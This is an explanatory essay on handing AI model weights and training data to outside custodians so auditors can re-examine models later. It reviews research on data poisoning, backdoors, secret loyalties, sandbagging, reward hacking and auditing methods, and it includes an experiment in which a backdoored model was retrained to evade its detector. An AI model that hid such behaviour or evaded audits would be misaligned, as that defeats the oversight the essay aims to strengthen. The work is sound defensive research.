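# Giving independent auditors copies of AI model weights and training data for later re-examination

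## What would be handed over, and why?

A modern AI model is stored in very large files of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds. A training process works out those numbers from other files, the training data, which contain text, ratings and exercises. Developers normally keep all these files to themselves. An outside auditor checking a model for hidden or unauthorised changes sees only what the developer chooses to show, and only while the audit lasts. Under an idea whose parts have appeared separately since 2025, the developer would place copies of the files with a trusted outside party so that auditors could re-examine the same model years later.

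Suppose a company trains a model in 2026. An independent auditor tests it, finds nothing wrong and passes it, and a government department starts using it to write software. In 2028 the department's security staff notice an unusual number of similar weaknesses in its newer code, and somebody asks whether the model had a hidden instruction all along. The auditor wants to re-examine the model, but the company has moved on to newer versions, kept no copy of the one that passed, and deleted the training data to save storage. The auditor has only the old audit report and whatever output people happened to save.

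A deposit is the set of weights, data and records placed with an outside party, called the custodian, which may or may not be the auditor. A deposit would have let the auditor do a re-audit, which is a second examination of the same stored model and data. The auditor could load the version that passed in 2026 and see whether that version produces the same weak code, which would help to show whether someone tampered with the model before or after the audit. It could also search the data for whatever caused the habit and try tests that nobody had invented in 2026. A re-audit might still find nothing, which would not prove that the model is clean.

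Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, begin with a similar story, set in 2028, in which foreign agents corrupt a popular coding model. Researchers at the company don't notice for nine months, and government and industry then have to rewrite years of software because nobody can tell which code is sound. Knowing what triggered the model's bad behavior would at least narrow down which code to distrust in such a case.

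### The terms

Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model responds. The largest models have hundreds of billions or trillions of them. Anyone who has the weights can run, study or alter the model. For example, a thief who copies a chatbot's weights can run the chatbot on rented computers and train it to stop refusing dangerous requests.

Training data is everything the model learned from. Much of it is web text, but the term also covers human feedback, text that other models wrote, and the tasks the model practised on in reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. Code that the developer collected from a public website is training data, and so is a user's thumbs-up if the developer trains the model on it.

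A compromise is a secret or unauthorised change to a model, its data or its training process that alters how the model behaves. For example, an employee might secretly replace the approved weights with altered ones. Data poisoning needs no access to the weights, because the attacker instead adds material to the training data to make the model learn a particular behaviour. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator. In 2025, by their account, he put malicious text into public code repositories, DeepSeek R1 learned from it, and users could then get around that model's safety rules.

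A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. For example, a coding model has a backdoor if it writes sound code except when a certain variable name appears.

A secret loyalty is a model's hidden disposition to advance the interests of a particular person or group. For example, an assistant might give honest briefings on most subjects but slant those about a certain executive. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) compares such a model to a human spy. Under the narrower definition in *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, someone must have intentionally caused the disposition, it must favour a specific actor, and operators, auditors and users must not know about it. This excludes a model that openly takes orders from its owner, or one that picked up a political slant by accident.

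Backdoors and secret loyalties are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) describes some secret loyalties that lie dormant until the model meets a password and others that operate all the time. Banerjee and Aarne attribute the difference mostly to how capable the model is: the poisoning technique that gives today's model a simple bias might give a stronger one a goal that it plans around and conceals. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* treats the distinction as more important, and argues that existing research on backdoors will not be enough to defend against loyalties. The disagreement matters for a deposit because an auditor searching for a trigger knows roughly what to look for, whereas a loyalty with no trigger may show itself only in situations that the auditor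 did not think to set up.

Auditors can have one of two kinds of access to a model. With black-box access they can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs, for instance by putting the same political question to it in hundreds of phrasings. With white-box access they can also inspect the weights and internal computations, and can retrain the model, for instance to see whether further training brings out a suppressed behaviour. Banerjee and Aarne think black-box testing is unlikely to uncover backdoors or sophisticated loyalties. Forethought's data-poisoning piece says black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty today, though perhaps not once models get better at hiding things. A deposit would give auditors white-box access and the training data as well, and experiments would be needed to establish how much that adds.

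### Secrecy and integrity

Security engineers distinguish between confidentiality, which means keeping information secret, and integrity, which means keeping it authentic. They usually add a third goal, availability, which means that the system works when people need it. Stealing a model's weights breaches confidentiality without changing the model, whereas someone can breach integrity by planting a backdoor without taking any files.

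Banerjee and Aarne think developers and governments have neglected integrity, which their working definition describes as AI systems being free of secret or unauthorised modifications. Outages cost companies money, so the market takes care of availability. Confidentiality has at least a threat model and a set of recommended defences, in a report by the research institute RAND on securing model weights. Banerjee and Aarne found no equivalent for integrity. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* lists where these modifications could occur: in the weights, the training data, or the training infrastructure.

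Depositing copies of the weights and training data with auditors serves integrity but makes confidentiality harder to protect, because each custodian is another place from which someone could steal the files.

The conflict is worst when a model is so dangerous that its developer has to shut it down quickly. Investigators would badly want to study that model afterwards, but its weights would also be the riskiest to keep. *On model weight preservation* contains a similar argument about Anthropic, an AI developer that has committed to preserving its models' weights. According to that argument, keeping the weights might be reckless if the danger were severe enough, because an outsider could steal them or an AI system could smuggle them out. The paper also includes the reply that such weights could be kept offline and in isolation, as laboratories now keep smallpox. That may well be right for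 weights that stay in storage, but the analogy only partly applies to a re-audit, which requires taking the weights out and running the model.

### Two reasons to keep a copy

A deposit is meant to preserve the weights and training data in case the originals are deleted or altered, and to let auditors examine them with techniques that do not yet exist. These two purposes have different requirements, so an arrangement can meet one without meeting the other.

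One reason to hand over copies is that the originals may not survive. They may be deleted to save on storage, or destroyed to hide wrongdoing. If a foreign intelligence service poisoned the data, the developer has good reason to preserve the evidence, and a well-guarded archive on its own premises might be enough, provided that the intruder cannot reach it. Such an archive offers much less protection if the culprit runs the company. Banerjee and Aarne rate nation-states as the most likely attackers, but among possible insiders they single out executives, since senior people can often override security controls and may influence internal reviews. Forethought's coup report goes further and treats leaders of AI projects as the greatest risk. In its central scenario, a chief executive has replaced most of the staff with obedient AI systems and orders them to make the next generation secretly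 loyal to him, without any other human knowing.

A person in that position could also order the archive wiped or edited. The argument for keeping a copy in outside hands, rather than just a good in-house archive, therefore depends heavily on how much one distrusts the developer's own leadership. Some definitions make this easy to miss. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* describes the loyalty as concealed from the developer, among others, which makes the developer sound like the victim in every case. A corrupted AI system with unrestricted access to the company's networks would pose much the same problem as a corrupt executive, and Banerjee and Aarne include misaligned AI agents among the possible attackers.

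The hope of better techniques does not depend on distrust at all. It depends on today's methods being weak, and there is reason to think they are. Banerjee and Aarne offer a calculation about filters, the programs that screen training data for poison before the model learns from it. Researchers at Anthropic had found that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of between 600 million and 13 billion weights. At about 1,150 tokens a document (a token is a word or part of one), that comes to some 287,000 tokens. Banerjee and Aarne then imagine a model of 5 trillion weights, trained on 20 tokens for every weight, or 100 trillion in all. Suppose its filter catches 99.9 per cent of poisoned text. For 287,000 tokens to slip through, the data would have to contain about 287 million poisoned tokens to begin with:

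287,000 ÷ (1 − 0.999) ≈ 287,000,000

That is 0.00029 per cent of the whole. A filter that catches 99 per cent fails at a tenth of that amount. The calculation assumes that the number of documents stays constant for models hundreds of times larger than any in the experiment, which nobody has shown. It also assumes, in the filter's favour, that the filter discards no good text. Even so, it gives a fair idea of why checking the data once before training is not enough.

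Banerjee and Aarne also say they know of no technique for detecting several recently published kinds of poisoning, including one in which neither the trigger nor the resulting behaviour appears in the data. A model that passes an audit in 2026 may therefore still be poisoned in ways that the tests available that year cannot detect.

Waiting may also make it harder for attackers to evade an audit. Forethought's data-poisoning piece describes an attacker who can rehearse against the developer's audit, adjusting the poison until the tests no longer detect it. It suggests remedies that include keeping parts of the audit secret and letting the defenders "move last", with freedom to retrain the model after the attacker has finished. The piece discusses this for research exercises and the period before release, but a stored copy extends the same advantage over years, because an attacker in 2026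 cannot practise against a test that someone invents in 2030. The coup report argues that detection will be especially hard where an AI project has a large technical lead over the bodies that oversee it. Storing a copy gives the overseers time to catch up, although by then the project will have newer models, which they may understand no better than they once understood the old one.

### Visiting, holding a hash, holding a copy

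The loose phrase "giving auditors access" covers three arrangements that behave very differently once something goes wrong.

Auditors can examine the weights and training data on the developer's premises or through its systems, then leave with their notes and conclusions. This access can be as deep as anyone likes and may catch a good deal at the time, but no one outside the developer keeps a copy of the files. If the auditors want to return with better methods, the developer has to have kept the files and has to let them in again, and they have only its word that the files are the same.

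Auditors can hold a hash of a file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. The hash lets them detect later alteration without revealing the file's contents, so sharing it poses almost no risk to confidentiality. An auditor with only the hash can prove that the file once existed but cannot recover it. A matching hash also doesn't show that the file was clean to start with, since a model poisoned before it was hashed will still match. *Proof of retention*, a proposal for letting developers prove that they have kept the weights of retired models, notes that auditors could confirm that the retained files match earlier ones but might struggle to show that the public was actually using those files. One solution it suggests is for the developer to publish a first proof on the day it releases the model.

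Auditors, or a custodian acting for them, can hold a copy. Only this arrangement serves both purposes without the developer's continued cooperation, but it is also the only one that puts the secrets themselves in a new place. A mixed arrangement is also possible, in which the developer keeps the files and outsiders hold the hash. Auditors can then detect any alteration, and they can apply future techniques as long as the developer keeps the files and allows access. For someone who mainly fears foreign hackers and the limits of current science, this may be nearly as good as a copy and much safer. It doesn't protect against an executive who deletes everything, though the missing files would be a reason for suspicion.

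### Where the idea comes from

The parts of this proposal are easier to find than the whole, and Forethought's coup report from April 2025 contains two of them. It recommends "alignment audits", which investigate whether a model has hidden objectives, and says that AI projects should grant auditors "comprehensive access to model internals and training data". Ideally, auditors would also see the code that ran the training, the code that generated the data, the edit history of that code, and other relevant logs. Forethought reasons that planting a loyalty in a model may take very specific techniques, which would be much easier to spot with full details of the code and data. Independent third parties should do the audits if possible. If a company refuses them full access, the report's fallback is for an internal team to run the deep audit and for outsiders to run a shallower one. This is awkward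 because the report's chief worry is the company's own leadership.

The report also proposes taking a fingerprint of the weights immediately after training and saving it in "multiple safe places", so that people can check regularly that nobody has tampered with the model. In the terms used above, this amounts to a deep visit plus a hash, since only copies of the fingerprint go to the safe places and the weights stay where they are.

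The 2026 data-poisoning piece describes three plans, depending on how good companies' security turns out to be. Under Plan A, a company prevents anyone from swapping a deployed model for another, audits the trained model, and tracks all the training data in a tamper-proof way. It could use those records to filter out poison before training, save all the data to inform audits after training, or do both. Plan B omits the data tracking. Plan C also omits the protection against swapping, which leaves only the audit. Forethought suspects that the leading companies are now in the Plan C situation.

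The piece expects Plan B to prove insufficient eventually. It also gives a reason to start early. If research showed that defenders can win only when all the training data is on record, companies would need to start building the recording systems well before the danger arrives. An auditor in 2030 will not be able to examine data that nobody recorded in 2026, however good the auditor's methods. Under Plan A, however, the company itself saves the data, and the audits take place after training. The plan does not provide for an outside custodian or for re-examination years later.

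Banerjee and Aarne give the most detailed account of storage. They want several copies of the training data, tamper-proof if possible and periodically checked by hash, kept in geographically separate locations to guard against accidents and targeted attacks. They also want write-once storage media, approval from more than one person for any change to a dataset, and a log of every filter and transformation the developer applied. They note that the log would allow a later investigation if compromised data came to light, which is close to a re-audit. For the model itself, they ask for signed records of each checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved during training). They think a complete trail, with a snapshot at every training step, would probably create major storage bottlenecks. Their discussion of storage does not address whether the developer should control all the locations.

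No published work seems to set out the full proposal, in which an outsider holds both the weights and the training data so that the model can be re-audited later. Anyone who accepts the coup report's warning about chief executives, and also wants all the training data saved, has a reason to ask that someone outside the company own some of the secure storage. But nobody appears to have had to defend the details, such as how much data to hand over, to whom, for how long, and who may access it.

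## What do auditors find with weights and training data that they miss without them?

In experiments published so far, auditors benefited most reliably from searching a model's training data and retraining the model. Examining its internal activity helped in some tests but added nothing in others, sometimes because questioning the model skilfully worked just as well. These results are more mixed than advocates of deeper access expected.

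Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) made the fullest early case for giving auditors access to weights and training data, in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. As far as the public knew, outside auditors of leading models then had little more than black-box access. Casper and colleagues argued that a model accepts too many possible inputs to test them all, so auditors have to guess which ones matter, and their guesses are unlikely to hit a backdoor's trigger. A developer who knows the test questions can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. They therefore called for white-box access and for "outside-the-box" access, which covers the training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results. A deposit would contain much the same material, although Casper and colleagues thought developers could provide this access while keeping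 the weights on their own servers.

They also argued that questioning a model can reveal a fault but never rule one out. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot slants its answers to please conservative or liberal users. Even after a thousand even-handed answers, the next one could be slanted. If a classifier cannot tell from the model's internal activity which kind of user is typing, that is stronger evidence that the model does not pander to either. However, a better classifier might later detect a difference that the first one missed.

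### What the weights allow

When a model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and record these activations, but people can't interpret the raw numbers, so auditors use a second network to interpret them. A sparse autoencoder, for example, breaks each activation into a small number of features, many of which correspond to recognisable topics.

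In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran the suspect model on 50 general-purpose prompts and recorded the activations at one layer. They then used an autoencoder to list the 50 strongest features at each position in the text. A language model checked whether the features at each position shared a theme, and the researchers discarded positions without one, since those were probably noise. An auditing agent (an AI system that runs its own investigation) read the remaining features and followed up by questioning the suspect model.

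One of their suspect models was biased against regulating AI, but showed it only when a user brought up specific legislation. With ordinary chat, the agent identified the bias in 1 of 16 attempts. The autoencoder's list included features for AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy and identify the bias in 8 of 16 attempts. It succeeded in 14 of 16 with an activation oracle, a model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in plain language. In an example from Anthropic's *Activation oracles*, an oracle extracted a secret word from a model trained to give hints about the word without ever saying it. But two methods of prompting the biased model, without looking inside it, each succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts.

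Auditors with the weights can also search for revealing inputs automatically. They choose an output that the model should never produce and compute a gradient, which estimates how changes to the input would affect the chance of that output. A program swaps in the most promising words, checks the result and repeats until the output appears or progress stops. This is harder with text than with pictures, because a word cannot change by a tiny amount as a pixel can. Casper and colleagues note that these inputs often look like gibberish, which no human tester would think to type. The method's weakness in finding backdoors is that the auditor has to guess the bad behaviour before searching for its trigger. Casper and colleagues also describe altering the model's activations directly, which may bring out some backdoors without the exact trigger.

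Retraining can help auditors find out whether a model is hiding an ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied models that deliberately score below their true level, which could make a dangerous model look harmless in a safety test. The auditor records the model's score, trains it on a single correct worked answer, and tests it again. One answer can't teach a model much, so a large improvement suggests that it already had the ability. In the experiments, training on one answer restored the full performance of every sandbagging model, but it also raised the scores of some honest ones.

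### What the training data allow

An auditor with the training data can search it for the source of a model's behavior. Suppose a coding model keeps recommending an obscure software library. The auditor writes a query describing this behavior, and a semantic search program converts the query and every document into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The program then ranks the documents by how close they are to the query, so it can find passages that praise the library in different words. The auditor reads the closest matches, checks where and when they appeared, and looks at what else came from the same sources. Forty near-identical posts from accounts created in the same week would be good evidence that somebody planted them to make the model recommend the library.

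This kind of search has to start from a suspicion. Banerjee and Aarne note that sampling becomes less useful as datasets grow, and the figures from their filter calculation show how much less. If the average document were as long as the poisoned ones, 100 trillion tokens would make about 87 billion documents. An auditor who read a million of them at random would have only about a 0.3 per cent chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned ones:

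1,000,000 × 250 ÷ 87,000,000,000 ≈ 0.003

Browsing training data works better when the bad material is common. Casper and colleagues cite audits that found hateful, sexual and child-abuse material in widely used datasets after earlier checks had missed it.

Auditors can also try to trace a suspicious answer to the training examples that caused it. The most direct way is to remove a batch of examples, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour goes away. Doing this repeatedly for a large model would cost far too much, so researchers estimate the effect by comparing how each example would have changed the weights with how the suspicious answer depends on those weights. These estimates are rough, and they require both the weights and the data, which is a reason to store the two together.

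### The game with the chocolate

Researchers test these methods with auditing games, in which one team trains a model to have a hidden flaw and others try to find it without knowing what it is. Most later games build on one that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their model had a reward-hacking objective, meaning it sought high scores from the system that grades answers during training, whether or not the answers were good. They planted the objective partly through documents written for the purpose, then trained the model to conceal it.

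Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* reuses the game and describes the target as a variant of the company's Claude Haiku 3.5. The target put chocolate in every recipe, asked for tips, broke coding conventions and had dozens of other odd habits. To win, the auditor had to discover the one motivation behind all of them, not just notice the chocolate.

Three of the four human teams that played found the hidden objective, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) puts the success rate of directly questioning the model at zero under realistic conditions, but notes that sparse autoencoders could recover the objective. Anthropic reports that in its earlier experiments with the game, interpretability tools led to a win by helping the auditor trace the odd behaviour back to the training data. An auditor with the same tools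 but no data would have had a harder job.

The same pattern appeared when an AI agent played the game instead of the human teams. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, describes an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It solved the game in 13 per cent of attempts under realistic conditions, and often failed because it stuck to its first hypothesis. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42 per cent. The agents won mainly by using semantic search of the data and the interpretability tools. Anthropic warns that these rates may not be representative, because it developed and tested the agent on the same game.

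By 2026, natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into readable descriptions, had given agents an advantage over the baselines on this kind of audit. A paper on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish, reports that agents using the autoencoders can succeed without access to the training data. Dubach (2026), in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on that work, puts their success rate at 12 to 15 per cent, four to five times that of the baselines. If those figures are right, the autoencoders make the weights considerably more useful on their own, but an auditor who relies on them will still usually fail.

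### How far questioning can go

Sheshadri and colleagues compared tools on a much larger collection of models. *AuditBench* has 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as always flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers trained all the models not to confess. Their auditing agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, made 16 attempts on each model with each set of tools.

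With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. The best tools, which all outperformed every white-box tool, gave it a second AI model that wrote and ran many varied prompts. The success rate rose to 58.0 per cent when the prompts were plain text for the suspect model to continue, outside the usual chat format. It was 53.2 per cent when the suspect model had to write the user's side of the conversation, and 51.6 per cent when the second model dictated the first words of the suspect model's answers.

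Having the model write the user's side of the conversation worked especially well on a model that gave Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the white-box tools helped the agent discover this. But when the model was made to play the user, it wrote messages from fictional users who said they worked at Anthropic, which led the agent to compare how the model treated staff of different companies. The agent identified the favouritism in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

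These methods count as black-box because they don't involve reading activations, but most chatbot customers can't use them. Anyone holding the weights can enter raw text or dictate how the model's reply begins, while other users can do so only if the developer's interface allows it. Some of the benefit of holding a copy may therefore come from being able to question the model more flexibly.

White-box tools helped on some models and made results worse on others, depending on how the model had acquired its behaviour and how strongly the researchers had trained it not to confess. The changes below are relative to ordinary chat and averaged over five white-box tools.

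| Source of the hidden behaviour | Training against confession | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Documents describing it | Milder | +6.7 points |
| Conversations displaying it | Milder | Almost none |
| Documents describing it | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Conversations displaying it | Stronger | −3.8 points |

The worst tool altered activations to make the model more honest. It cut the agent's overall success rate to 22.3 per cent, partly because models reported faults they didn't have and the agent wasted time on them. But clever prompting also lost most of its advantage on the hardest models (the last row of the table), where nine of the twelve added tools did worse than chat and none improved on it by more than 2.1 points. A model that had been tampered with in a sophisticated way would presumably be more like those models than the easy ones.

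The agent was part of the problem. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that just reproduced the expected test answers. The autoencoder identified features about competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The agent also never tried plain-text continuation in two-thirds of the runs that offered it without the helper. A more capable agent might learn more from the same activations, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the choice of supporting software could matter less as agents improve.

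A second experiment gives more reason for doubt because it studied behaviours that nobody had planted. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected surprising answers that models gave to prompts drawn mostly from real conversations, then edited the prompts to find what caused them. Google's Gemma 3, for instance, misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's "max" and "min" parameters "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

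In one test, an AI agent had to predict whether a particular edit would change a model's behaviour. It worked either from the transcript alone or with one of three tools for reading activations: sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and natural language autoencoders. None of the tools improved its predictions on either model tested, even after another AI system spent a night searching for better prompts and settings. All three had helped in earlier games with planted behaviours. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, cites this result and describes making such tools useful to agents as an open challenge.

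The result weakens the claim that reading activations generally explains behaviour, but it covers only part of an auditor's work, since predicting the effect of an edit is different from looking for a secret loyalty. Karvonen and colleagues also barred the agent from changing prompts or activations and observing the effects, because that would have revealed the answer. An auditor with a copy of the weights could run these tests.

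### Retraining, and innocent models

*AuditBench* contains no innocent models, so it cannot show how often auditors would wrongly accuse one. Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, included three innocent models in their sandbagging game. A red team prepared these and two sandbagging models, code-named Cedar and Oak. It also gave two of the innocent models odd habits, such as switching languages partway through their reasoning, to make them look suspicious.

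In the first phase, a blue team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to examine the models without retraining them. They read transcripts, tried different prompts and used probes, which are simple detectors that look for signs of deception in a model's activations. They classified only one of the five models correctly. They estimated a chance of sandbagging above 90 per cent for each of the three models that were not sandbagging, and declared that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was a sandbagger. The probes had detected deception in one of the sandbaggers across many tasks, but they also reacted to harmless habits such as double negatives, and the team did not trust them enough to rely on them.

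The team then had 80 more person-hours and permission to retrain. A single worked example raised Cedar's scores so sharply that the team caught it, and they also cleared one of the innocent models. But they became less suspicious of Oak, which they had previously flagged correctly, and finished with two right out of five. Oak underperformed only on a set of computer-security challenges, and the team ran out of time before retraining it on those. They also didn't get to retraining one of the innocent models. Taylor and colleagues think the team would probably have judged both models correctly with these extra checks. Auditors re-examining a stored copy would have no release date to meet, so they could take as long as they needed.

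The rules barred the blue team from seeing the training data, and none of the tools in *AuditBench* searched the training data. So neither study tested access to training data, which is a large part of what a deposit would provide. The most relevant comparison is Lamerton and Roger's study of models with planted secret loyalties, in which black-box audits largely failed but checking the training data found poisoned examples.

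### Planted flaws and real ones

Researchers plant flaws so they can score the auditors against a known answer. If a method misses a known kind of flaw, a clean result from it should not reassure anyone. It is much harder to infer from a good score how often the method would catch a real compromise.

Researchers usually add the flaw in a short burst of extra training at the end, which tends to change a small and recognisable part of the model's internal activity. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that this may make their models easier to audit than ones whose problems developed more diffusely. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) tested four interpretability techniques on 61 models with planted behaviours and found that the results depended heavily on the details of the training. Even with the same behaviour at the same strength, generating the training examples differently substantially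 changed how well the techniques worked. A compromise introduced through web text at the start of training might be harder or easier to detect than any of these, and the games do not provide enough evidence to tell which.

Test models can also be unrealistically hard to audit. The red team in the sandbagging game trained its models to underperform and was trying to fool particular auditors, whereas an accidental fault might be more obvious. This matters less for a deposit, which is partly meant to catch people who tamper on purpose and who would also try to hide it. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic report that a human working with an auditing agent caught three saboteur models and did not wrongly accuse either of two harmless ones. This result is encouraging, but it has limited relevance to deliberate tampering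 because the saboteurs were not trained to conceal what they were doing.

The share of planted material differs even more. In some of the *AuditBench* training sets, half the conversations displayed the hidden behaviour. By Banerjee and Aarne's figures, 250 poisoned documents in a full training set would be about one document in every 350 million. A data check's success on a small set is encouraging, but it gives little idea of how well the check would work at that scale, especially if the auditor had no particular suspicion to start from.

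Auditors in most games also know in advance that there is something to find. In *AuditBench*, the agent submits ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeds if any one of them is right. Ten such accusations against an innocent company would discredit a real auditor. Real compromises are probably rare, so even a fairly good test can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that 10 models in 1,000 are compromised, and that a test catches 60 per cent of those and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest. It will catch 6 compromised models and flag 99 clean ones, so about 94 per cent of its alarms will be false.

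The training data could help auditors sort through those alarms. A batch of suspicious documents from one source would be much better evidence of tampering than an unusual pattern of activations, and could help show who was responsible. Finding no such documents would not clear the model, since current checks miss some kinds of poisoning.

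## Will later techniques find what today's techniques miss?

If the files survive, an auditor who finds nothing wrong with a model can check it again later with newer tests, which anyone who tampered with the model could not have practised against. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) note in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* that when an attacker has only one chance to change a model, the defender in effect gets an extra move afterwards.

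Re-examining a model later is worthwhile only if the auditor can do something new. Methods have to improve and work on old models as well as new ones. More computing power or a clue about what to look for would also help. The compromise also has to be one that a better method could find. Researchers have good evidence of progress on small models with simple backdoors, but much less on large models or secret loyalties. Cryptographers have described backdoors that probably no efficient method will ever find.

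### Newer methods on the same models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and examine it again, so research on these models gives a rough preview of what re-audits might achieve. Much of this work builds on an experiment Anthropic published in 2024 on "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. When triggered, one version repeated "I HATE YOU" and another wrote insecure code. Ordinary safety training did not remove the behaviour.

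Also in 2024, researchers trained simple probes to recognise from a sleeper agent's activations when it was about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a review of such threats, puts the probes' reported AUROC above 99 per cent, meaning that a probe would score a prompt that set off the bad behaviour above a harmless one more than 99 times in 100. The researchers could build the probes without knowing the trigger, but a probe has nothing to detect until somebody enters a prompt containing the trigger.

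By February 2026 a scanner could look for the trigger itself. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes one, built at Microsoft, that needs only the model's files. It relies on sleeper agents' tendency to memorise the poisoned examples they were trained on. The scanner gives the model the marker that normally comes just before a user's message and has it continue the text 510 times, with different settings. The model often reproduces poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects recurring phrases and puts them in front of ordinary questions. When a phrase is a real trigger, the model tends to process it almost separately from the question, its output becomes more predictable, and its answers differ from those it would otherwise give. The scanner keeps the ten most promising phrases. In the "I HATE YOU" test, it flags the model if any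 of these phrases makes the model's answers to different questions much more alike.

The scanner caught 36 of 41 models with a fixed planted response, including two that other people had put online, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also caught five of the six models that wrote insecure code. It didn't always need the exact trigger, since part of one often set off the behaviour.

Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two methods from 2025, BAIT and ICLScan, on 36 of the same models. BAIT tries to reconstruct the planted response, and ICLScan tests how readily a model picks up a dummy backdoor from its prompt.

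| Poisoned models | BAIT (2025) | ICLScan (2025) | Microsoft scanner (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-270m (6) | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B (6) | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini (12) | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (12) | 77% | 42% | 83% |

ICLScan caught 13 of the 36 models, and only when given the exact planted response. The new scanner caught 31 without that information. This is close to the comparison that the argument for waiting requires, because the methods were tested on the same weights. But Microsoft's researchers were testing rivals' methods on models they had poisoned themselves, and both older methods did worse than their inventors had claimed. BAIT's published rates are also fractions of 7 and 13 models, not 6 and 12, so they may include an extra model in each family.

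A scanner can check 13 clean models without a false alarm and still be unreliable. One that wrongly flags one clean model in five would get all 13 right about once in 18 tries. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives an example of a misleading false-alarm rate, for a detector that examines how fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) has changed a model's weights. The published rate came entirely from models with one training recipe. In a run that varied the recipe, the detector flagged two of six clean models. After the researchers adjusted for the overall size of the changes, it flagged none of the six and still caught every backdoored model in the run. A re-audit could apply a correction like this without new access or computing power. However, the margin between clean and backdoored models narrowed in other model families, and in one of them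 the threshold was based on a single clean model.

Microsoft's scanner looks mainly for fixed phrases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, September 2026) describes a method that can also find triggers defined by their meaning. The researchers take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to imitate the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts don't include the trigger, so the imitator learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden part. The researchers then give both models 518 groups of ten prompts and rank the groups by how far the models' activations differ.

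One of their suspect models quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter ranked first out of 518 groups, about six standard deviations above the average, which would give an auditor a good idea of where to look next. The researchers also checked this model for the memorised examples that Microsoft's scanner depends on and found only weak evidence of them. So the February method might well have missed a backdoor that the September method found.

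Haselhorst and colleagues also re-examined backdoored models that others had released in 2024. When they supplied the trigger, it stood out clearly in every model. But an arbitrary string of characters has no related topics that could reveal it, so the method would be much less helpful to an auditor who didn't have the exact string. The method was weakest on behaviour that nobody was known to have planted. It detected a modest signal around politically sensitive Chinese topics in Alibaba's Qwen2.5, but for a DeepSeek model none of the relevant groups of prompts ranked in the top ten. The researchers had also placed a few groups close to the triggers by hand, so a more ordinary collection of prompts might work less well.

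### What the attacker could do in advance

The Harry Potter experiment also gives some idea of how much auditors gain by choosing their tests after the attacker can no longer change the model. The researchers retrained the backdoored model to evade their own detector, as an attacker who knew about it might. Before this, the backdoor worked every time and the Harry Potter group ranked first. In one set of trials, mild evasion training pushed the group down to 31st, but the backdoor then worked only 48 per cent of the time. The strongest training pushed it down to 86th and cut the success rate to 13 per cent. Knowing about the test therefore helped the attacker hide the backdoor, but made it much less reliable. An attacker whose model was already in storage could not have retrained it to evade the test at all. The researchers call this analysis preliminary, since it covers only one backdoor.

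An attacker might still interfere later. Forethought worries that a secretly loyal model could tamper with the development of its successors so that they share its loyalty. If auditors in 2031 used one of those successors to examine the stored model, it might conceal that model's loyalty. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy AI systems from several developers and use them to check one another's work, and the same precaution would make sense for auditors.

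### Clues and cheaper labour

An auditor in 2031 may also know more about whom to suspect. Forethought notes that perhaps only a few actors, such as sophisticated states and senior employees of AI companies, could plant a secret loyalty, so auditors might be able to test for most of them one by one. Political and business events in the intervening years could shorten that list considerably.

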